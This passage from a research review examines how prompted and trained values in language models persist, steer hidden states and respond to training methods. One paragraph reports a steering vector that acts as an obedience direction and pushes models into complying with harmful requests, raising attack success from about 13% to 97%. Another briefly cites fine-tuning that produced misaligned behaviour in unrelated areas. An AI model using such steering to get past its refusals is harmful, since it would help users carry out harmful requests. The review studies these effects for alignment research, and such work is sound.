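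The study includes no value prompt, so it performs none of the four tests of a prompted shift. It does show why such tests need an unsteered comparison. If a default priority can move by 0.16 over five steps, a researcher who tracks only the steered model could mistake ordinary movement for the prompt losing its effect.

### Why the findings differ

| Study | What the researchers measured | Who else took part | Repeats of the instruction |
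|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Support for benevolence in each answer | Nobody, only a list of questions | None |
| Liscio and colleagues | Balance of two values in the hidden states | A simulated user pressing for a value | Standing prompt, with corrections in one method |
| Dongre and colleagues | Difference from GPT-4.1's word probabilities | A user with conflicting requests, or a service agent | Standing prompt, with two reminders in some runs |
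| Atif and colleagues | A judge's label on two five-step scales | Another persona, often with other values | Full persona at every turn |
| Wu and colleagues | Choices between two actions | Nobody, only an escalating story | No value instruction |

Part of the disagreement comes from how finely the researchers measured change. A persona whose support for tradition weakens from strong to moderate still counts as traditional under Atif and colleagues' rules, but the change would show up clearly on Kim and colleagues' 20-point scale. Drift in 2% to 6% of personas is therefore compatible with gradual weakening in many more.

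A user's messages matter because they are instructions too. In *Model vs. User*, pressure from the user alone moved the assistant's values, and adding a system prompt in the same direction changed little for Qwen and Llama 8B. The 100-turn conversations used a list of questions, which exerts no such pressure, so the prompted shift must have faded for another reason. A single sentence at the start may have less influence as the model's own answers accumulate after it.

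Repetition probably explains most of the difference between the 100-turn conversations and the agent society. Kim and colleagues stated the value once and saw it fade, while Atif and colleagues restated it every turn and saw little drift. The two studies differ in too many ways to prove this, but the comparison between plain and adaptive system prompts also supports this explanation for the value of power. In that comparison, however, reminders barely helped the Llama models maintain the value of security.

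For the user with the sick father, a standing instruction to take her ambition seriously is thus more likely to last than a remark in her first message. Even then, the developer should check the tenth answer as well as the first, because the model is likely to drift back towards favouring care, as it did in its original advice.

### Perspectives, critiques and stored notes

These results concern instructions that name a value, a persona or a format, and they may not extend to Segerer's other remedies. None of the five studies tests whether the effect of asking a model to reason from several perspectives, or to criticise its own drafts, lasts after the request is withdrawn.

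The effect of asking for several perspectives could fade in two ways. The model might stop presenting the libertarian and egalitarian cases after a few turns, which a user would notice. Or it might keep presenting them while its conclusions returned to its default, which would be much harder to notice. A test that only checked whether both cases still appeared would miss the second failure.

A shift prompted by self-criticism may last better while the criticism continues, because each round can act as a reminder. Adaptive prompting works similarly, although its critic was a separate model that had been told which value to protect. This doesn't establish whether the shift lasts after the criticism stops. Immoral instructions had an immediate effect on repeated moral self-correction, which suggests that self-correction offers little protection against contradictory instructions, at least for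 toxic language.

Critiques could reach a new session only if the software saved them, as it saves *Reflexion*'s notes between attempts and the summaries in Atif and colleagues' discussions. Neither records that a model undervalued what a particular user wanted. The software could save a note that, for example, this user cares about status and earlier advice left this out, and load it at the start of each session. The note would then be a value prompt at the first turn, much like the one in the 100-turn experiment. Its effect might last across many short conversations but fade during a very long one.

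A saved note would also preserve mistakes. If the user had praised status only because she was angry with her boss that day, the software would still give the remark full weight in every new conversation.

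## Prompted values compared with trained ones

A saved note works as a prompt, so it masks the model's default profile without changing it. It is less clear whether the prompt draws on whatever the model already uses when a question naturally calls for ambition, or mostly makes the model follow an instruction that happens to mention ambition.

### What a value prompt does inside the model

Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, looked for the difference between prompted and trained values in the hidden states of several small models, chiefly Qwen2.5-7B. They collected 26,334 questions that people had asked chatbots. The models answered them both with no standing instruction and with an instruction to prioritise one of Schwartz's ten values. GPT-4o-mini then sorted the replies by whether they expressed the value. For each condition, the researchers built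 a steering vector from the difference between the replies that expressed the value and those that did not. They call the vector from uninstructed replies intrinsic and the one from instructed replies prompted. An intrinsic vector for power captures how the model expresses power when a question brings it up, but not how highly power ranks in the model's default profile.

The two vectors for a value partly overlap. To isolate what is peculiar to each, the researchers subtracted the part that points along the other:

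$$v_{\text{int only}} = v_{\text{int}} - \frac{v_{\text{int}} \cdot v_{\text{prompt}}}{v_{\text{prompt}} \cdot v_{\text{prompt}}}\, v_{\text{prompt}}$$

For example, if the prompted vector were (4, 0) and the intrinsic one (3, 2), the remainder would be (0, 2). They then added each vector to Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states while the model answered the PVQ in five languages, and measured how much the score for the matching value rose.

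| Vector added | Rise on the six-point questionnaire | Rise in free-form answers, scored out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | 1.74 | 0.98 |
| Prompted | 2.21 | 1.04 |
| Intrinsic, overlap removed | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Prompted, overlap removed | 1.62 | 0.52 |

The prompted vector steers better than the trained one on the questionnaire, and it keeps most of its effect when the overlap between the two is removed. Both advantages almost disappear in free-form answers, which are closer to what a user reads.

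The overlap between prompted and intrinsic expression seems to carry the meaning of the value. When the researchers plotted the ten shared directions in two dimensions, they fell roughly into Schwartz's four groups, while the directions that separate prompted from intrinsic expression did not form the circle in Schwartz's model. Some of the individual units used in both kinds of expression respond to broad ideas, such as institutional risk for security. A value prompt therefore draws on representations that the model also uses without instructions.

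Value prompts also seem to work partly by making the model more obedient, whichever value they name. Han and colleagues subtracted the intrinsic vector from the prompted one for each of the ten values and found that the differences pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.476 (unrelated directions would score about 0). They added the average difference to models facing harmful requests, alongside a system prompt that encouraged compliance. On one set of requests, the attack success rate rose from 13.3% to 97.2% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 27.0% to 89.0% for Qwen2.5-7B.

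The way the researchers built the vectors makes this result likely. When a model is instructed to express a value and its reply doesn't express it, the model has disobeyed the instruction, so the two groups of replies differ partly in whether the model obeyed. That explains where the obedient component comes from, but the harmful requests show that it has real effects.

The two kinds of steering also produce different wording. Frequent words included "work" and "project" with the intrinsic vector for achievement, and "achievement" and "goals" with the prompted one. The whole vectors produced similarly varied text. Distinct word pairs made up 36.2% of all pairs with intrinsic vectors and 34.2% with prompted ones, and a version of the measure that corrects for length gave 0.298 for both. When the overlap between the vectors was removed, the shares were 40.2% and 20.3%. Steering with the part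 unique to prompting therefore tends to produce text that repeats the name of the value.

### Comparing 106 models with 95,000 people

*Do LLMs Have Values?* covers far more models but examines only their answers. The researchers asked 106 models 242 questions from the latest wave of the World Values Survey, posing each question in 625 situations, for about 150,000 queries per model. They scored every answer between 0 and 1, assigned each question to one or more of Schwartz's ten values, and averaged the scores for each value. They processed the answers of about 95,000 survey respondents in the same way.

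By this measure, the models are far from people. The average distance between humans was 0.527, while the 12 closed models listed in the paper averaged 0.984 from the human mean and the 10 open ones averaged 0.752. Most models were further from even their closest country than any two countries were from each other. The researchers call this "value crystallization", meaning that training condenses many human outlooks into one tight, idealised core. Their figures for spread support this less well. They describe the closed models as the most fully crystallised, but those models varied more on average than the open ones (0.159 against 0.110).

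The scores are doubtful. Five language models decided by majority vote which questions measure which values, and all five assigned "how important are friends in your life" to stimulation and conformity, although benevolence is the value that concerns people one is close to. Power comes second of the ten values in the resulting human ranking, whereas it came last in Schwartz and Bardi's samples. The scoring formula also doesn't correct for people who rate everything high or low, which may be why one of the five human types, about a quarter of respondents, scores low on every value.

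These problems affect one of the paper's more alarming claims. Most of the closed models most closely resembled a rare human type that values power, novelty and independence, and the researchers describe this as a match with an extreme power orientation. But power is among the top three values for only one of the 22 listed models, and that model resembles a different type. Most of the others share the type's preference for novelty or independence. The study is therefore better evidence of how a model's answers change between conditions, which are scored the same way, than of how models compare with people.

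### The formula and its parts

The researchers summarise those changes in the Prior–Environment–Cognition (PEC) framework, whose formula is

$$\mathbf{v} = C(P, E)$$

- $\mathbf{v}$ is the list of ten value scores that the model expresses.
- $P$, the prior, is the disposition stored in the weights. The researchers measure it by asking the questions with an empty system prompt and no reasoning.
- $E$, the environment, is the situation described in the prompt.
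- $C$, cognition, is the way the model gets from these two to an answer, either directly or by reasoning step by step.

To measure the parts separately, they approximate the formula by a sum,

$$\mathbf{v} = \mathbf{v}_P + \Delta\mathbf{v}_E + \Delta\mathbf{v}_C + \boldsymbol\varepsilon$$

in which the situation and the reasoning each shift the baseline $\mathbf{v}_P$, and $\boldsymbol\varepsilon$ takes up whatever is left, including any interaction between them. The general formula is hard to disagree with, because everything a model writes depends on its weights, its prompt and the way it generates text. The interest lies in how large the shifts are.

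The situations combined four kinds of pressure (economic hardship, social norms, risk to the community, and rank), each at five levels. For pressure of strength $p$, the researchers fitted the size of the shift in a value as $|\chi| p - \gamma p^2$, where $\chi$ is how easily the value moves at first and $\gamma$ is how quickly the effect levels off. If, for illustration, $|\chi|$ were 0.4 and $\gamma$ were 0.2, raising the pressure from 0.5 to 1 would increase the shift only from 0.15 to 0.20. Social norms significantly affected eight of the ten values, and rank affected six. Power, stimulation and hedonism moved most, while universalism and benevolence hardly moved. Self-transcendence values were also the hardest to shift in Liu, Liu and Shen's experiment with interacting agents, so two quite different methods now provide evidence that a model's preference for care changes little with its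 surroundings.

### Step-by-step reasoning is not neutral

The researchers prompted the models to reason by adding "Let's think step by step". Averaged over models, this raised hedonism by 0.056 and achievement by 0.047, the two largest gains, and lowered power by 0.014. On a six-point scale, the gain for hedonism would be a little over a quarter of a point. The researchers conclude that reasoning favours self-enhancement and conservation. The fall in power fits poorly with the claim about self-enhancement, but the result still matters for Segerer's proposal, because a request to deliberate can shift the answer before anyone names a viewpoint.

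The tilt also differs from the result in *Value Portrait*, where OpenAI's reasoning models scored higher on benevolence. The newer comparison isolates the effect of reasoning better, because the same model answered with and without reasoning, but its value scores are less trustworthy.

Reasoning also made models less responsive to their situation. Overall sensitivity, measured as the square root of the sum of all the squared sensitivities, fell from 1.58 to 1.39. This is a drop of 12%, not 8% as the paper states, and it agrees with the average ratio of 0.88 that the researchers use in later calculations. Sensitivity to economic, normative and hierarchical pressure fell by 10% to 14%, while sensitivity to risk rose by 13%. If a developer combined Segerer's remedies, reasoning might therefore weaken the adaptation to context that another part of the system is supposed to provide.

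### Training moves values in both directions

To see how training changes the prior, the researchers compared models before and after instruction tuning. Tuning moved some models' values a long way. On the paper's two-dimensional map, Qwen3-4B's distance from the human centre fell from 6.4 units to 0.9, while Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 1.7 to 7.7. Showing ten values in two dimensions distorts distances, so the exact numbers mean little, but the opposite directions are informative.

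According to the main text, instruction tuning shifts Qwen models almost directly towards the human reference point, but only nine of the 18 Qwen models in the appendix ended up closer to it. Training can therefore change a model's default value profile without bringing it closer to people's values. Developers who want a closer match have to aim for it and check whether training achieved it.

### Which values need training?

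The most practical part of the study is a table that matches each value with the cheapest method able to shift it. The researchers tried four methods on Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B: a prompt, step-by-step reasoning, supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and direct preference optimisation (DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers). The caption refers to formulas that divide each shift by its dose, such as the number of training examples. But a shift of 0.835 per training example is impossible on a scale from 0 to 1, so the entries must follow the simpler definition in the appendix, the absolute distance between the new score and the baseline:

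$$\Delta = |v_{\text{after}} - v_P|$$

An absolute distance has no direction. An entry of 0.5 shows that a value moved by half the scale, but not whether it moved the right way or stopped at the right place. These are some of the 20 rows:

| Model and value | Prompt | Reasoning | Supervised | DPO | Assigned to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, power | 0.165 | 0.500 | 0.835 | 0.495 | Training |
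| Llama, stimulation | 0.500 | 0.750 | 1.000 | 0.750 | Prompt |
| Llama, tradition | 0.203 | 0.323 | 0.551 | 0.358 | Training |
| Qwen, power | 0.330 | 0.330 | 0.835 | 0.335 | Training |
| Qwen, stimulation | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.875 | 0.625 | Training |
| Qwen, security | 0.303 | 0.065 | 0.308 | 0.131 | Prompt |
| Qwen, tradition | 0.192 | 0.143 | 0.227 | 0.093 | Pre-training |

Prompting is the chosen method for 13 of the 20 pairs of model and value, fine-tuning for four, reasoning for two, and further pre-training for one. Pre-training is the costly stage in which a model learns from a huge corpus. Nobody tried further pre-training, which is the default choice when all the cheaper methods have failed.

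Supervised fine-tuning moved the score further than a prompt did in 15 of the 20 pairs, but DPO did so in only 10, so fine-tuning is not always the stronger method.

The paper describes power both as one of the values that shift most easily with the situation and as a deeply rooted value that prompts can't correct. Its results fit the first description better. A prompt moved power in Qwen by 0.330, further than it moved security, universalism or conformity, all of which the table assigns to prompting. In a separate demonstration, a prompt raised Qwen's score for power from 0.44 to its target of 0.85. The table assigns power to training because of an extra rule, which recommends training whenever it moves a value much further than a prompt does, even if a prompt would be enough. The paper applies this rule unevenly, since a prompt moved stimulation by 0.500 in both models but only Qwen's was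 assigned to training.

Tradition seems more resistant to prompting. Prompts moved it by only about 0.2 in either model, and trying to raise it with a prompt had a negligible effect.

The researchers checked their recommendations on a separate set of safety-related questions. In 14 of 20 cases, the recommended method was the least resource-intensive one that worked. But a prompt was enough in 17 of the 20, including for the value of power in both models, so a developer who ignored the framework and always tried a prompt first would have done better. The threshold for success also seems to have changed, because a shift of 0.240 counted as a failure in the first table and one of 0.215 counted as a success in the check. All 20 figures for DPO are the same in both tables to three decimal places, so the researchers apparently did not measure that method again.

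### How developers train the remedies in

Developers can use each of Segerer's remedies to generate training data. They prompt the model to produce better answers, then train it to give such answers without the prompt. The main methods for doing this are several years old.

In context distillation, which Anthropic researchers described in 2021, the model learns to imitate its own prompted behaviour. If $c$ is the prompt, $x$ a question and $y$ an answer, training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to minimise

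$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{0}(y \mid c, x)\,\|\,p_\theta(y \mid x)\big)\right]$$

where $p_0$ is the original model with the prompt, $p_\theta$ is the trained model without it, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their answers. A developer could use it to build in a prompt such as "give the user's ambitions their full weight". The new default would copy the prompted answers with all their faults. If the prompt makes the model repeat the word "achievement", the trained model will learn to do so too.

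In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer against a written principle and rewrites the answer. The developers then train the model on the rewritten answers. In a further stage, a model judges which of two answers better fits a principle, and these judgments replace human ones in reinforcement learning. Segerer wants something similar from self-reflective feedback, but his version lacks an explicit standard. The written principles in Constitutional AI supply one, although the model still has to interpret them.

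In OpenAI's deliberative alignment, from 2024, a model reads a safety policy in its prompt, reasons about how the policy applies to a request, and answers. The developers then remove the policy from the prompt and train the model on the reasoning and the answer, so that it learns to recall the relevant rules without seeing them. Reddy and Liu (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Stabilizing Value Conflict Resolution*, credit the method with fewer needless refusals and better behaviour on unfamiliar kinds of request.

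All three methods make a behaviour available without an instruction. That removes one cause of fading, because the behaviour no longer depends on a sentence at the start of a long conversation, but a user could still push a trained model away from its new default. Training can also be more effective than prompting. For example, the ReTAS model assigned blame more accurately than the same model did with a prompt describing the same pattern of reasoning. It is unclear how deep such changes go. The hidden-state studies of moral self-correction examined prompted corrections, and a model trained on corrected answers might learn the same shortcuts.

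### Do trained values carry over to new problems?

Reddy and Liu tested whether training on value conflicts improves moral reasoning more generally. They used 1,146 requests in which two values conflict, such as a seller asking for a product description that plays down his phone charger's low power. Three commercial models each wrote reasoning and an answer for every request. Some of the reasoning was ordinary step-by-step text. The rest followed three stages inspired by annealing, the slow cooling of a metal into a stable state. In these, the model explored both values, weighed the trade-offs, and then committed to an action.

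The researchers trained small models on these examples and then applied reinforcement learning. They tested the models on simple moral scenarios, on harder cases that included Reddit posts, and on questions about sensitive topics. These are the results for the largest model, Qwen3.5 9B:

| Training | Simple scenarios | Harder cases | Sensitive topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 59.0% | 72.3% | 41.0% |
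| Answers without reasoning | 59.3% | 79.0% | 43.0% |
| Answers with ordinary reasoning | 61.0% | 80.3% | 46.3% |
| Answers with three-stage reasoning | 64.3% | 82.3% | 61.7% |

The researchers describe the gains from ordinary reasoning as mostly within the margin of error. The main exception was a one-billion-parameter Llama model, whose accuracy on simple scenarios rose from 34% to 85%. Three-stage reasoning did better throughout, so some of what the models learned carried over to different questions.

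All these questions have a correct answer, however, and a model can get better at them without giving ambition or care any more weight. The study also shows how a target for the model's values can enter the training data unintentionally. In the example that the researchers gave the three commercial models to imitate, an Instagram user wants her small flat to look like a penthouse, and the sample reasoning puts honesty above helpfulness. That ranking may well be right in this case, but the trained model learns it along with the method.

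The "geometric" part of the study measures how sharply the training loss rises when the weights change in the most sensitive direction. In the smallest model, this sharpness fell from about 4,084 with reinforcement learning alone to 1,218 with three-stage reasoning. A flatter loss landscape might help the behaviour survive later training, because small changes to the weights would disrupt it less, but the researchers did not test this by training the models further.

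Training can also change a model's behaviour in areas where the change is unwanted. *Do LLMs Have Values?* cites a 2026 *Nature* paper by Betley and colleagues in which fine-tuning on one narrow task led to misaligned behaviour in unrelated areas. A developer who trains a model to take ambition seriously in career advice would have to check that the training does not also make it more willing to help a user control a spouse.

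### Adapters, and the choice of a target

The closest comparison of prompted and trained values comes from Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*. They had PVQ answers from a nationally representative sample of 959 Americans and selected 152 profiles that differed as much as possible. For each request for advice, a language model rated how relevant each of the 19 values was. The software then calculated

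$$s_v = u_v \, r_v$$

where $u_v$ is how far the user rates value $v$ above or below their own average and $r_v$ is its relevance, which is 0, 0.5 or 1. The two values with the highest scores became the targets.

For the user with the sick father, suppose that achievement and caring for close others are both fully relevant, and that she rates them 0.9 and 0.4 above her average. Security is half relevant, and she rates it 0.6 above. Multiplying relevance by rating gives scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3, so the reply should favour achievement and care, which lets it take her ambition seriously without ignoring her father.

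The prompt named the two target values, along with relevant values that the user considered unimportant. The trained method used adapters, small sets of extra weights that software can attach to a model and remove again. The researchers trained one for each value, using DPO on pairs of replies that did and did not express it. They then compared the ranking of values in each reply with the user's own ranking, where a correlation of 1 would be a perfect match. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

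| Method | Match with the user's ranking | Logical quality, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| User's demographic details | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| User's full profile in the prompt | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| Two target values in the prompt | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| Adapters alone | 0.377 | 3.70 |
| Adapters and the two-value prompt | 0.522 | 3.41 |

A well-chosen prompt did about as well as training, and combining the two did much better than either alone. Poole and Jahanbakhsh take this to suggest that prompting and training provide complementary signals, which would fit the finding that prompted and intrinsic values overlap only partly. The combination may also have done better simply because two interventions have a stronger effect than one. Knowing the user's age, sex, ethnicity and politics barely helped, which is another reason for a model not to infer someone's priorities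 from their group.

Human readers saw smaller gains than the correlations suggest. When 51 people rated how strongly replies expressed the target values on a six-point scale, the two-value prompt raised the average from 4.44 to only 4.62. The researchers did not ask people to rate values in the adapters' replies. They tested the adapters on single replies to new dilemmas of the same artificial kind, so the study can't show whether the trained shift would outlast a prompted one in a long conversation.

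Adapters reduce the trade-off between durability and flexibility. If a developer changes the main weights, every user gets the new priorities, including those whom the old ones suited. The developer also has to choose these priorities before users ask anything, and has to retrain the model to correct a mistake. A prompt can be written after the user has described what she wants, but it works only while it is in the context, and its effect may fade. With adapters, the developer decides in advance only what it means to give a value such as achievement more weight, and the user's profile determines whether to attach that adapter.

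Someone still has to write or approve the examples each adapter learns from, and this is hardest for the values that models rank lowest. The model that scores replies may rate one as bad advice because it takes a wish for status seriously. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that their automatic judge marked some replies down for the values they expressed, because it scored replies produced with both adapters and a prompt much lower than human readers did. Users who put self-enhancement first, and so had the most reason to want a different default, also got the poorest match under every method.
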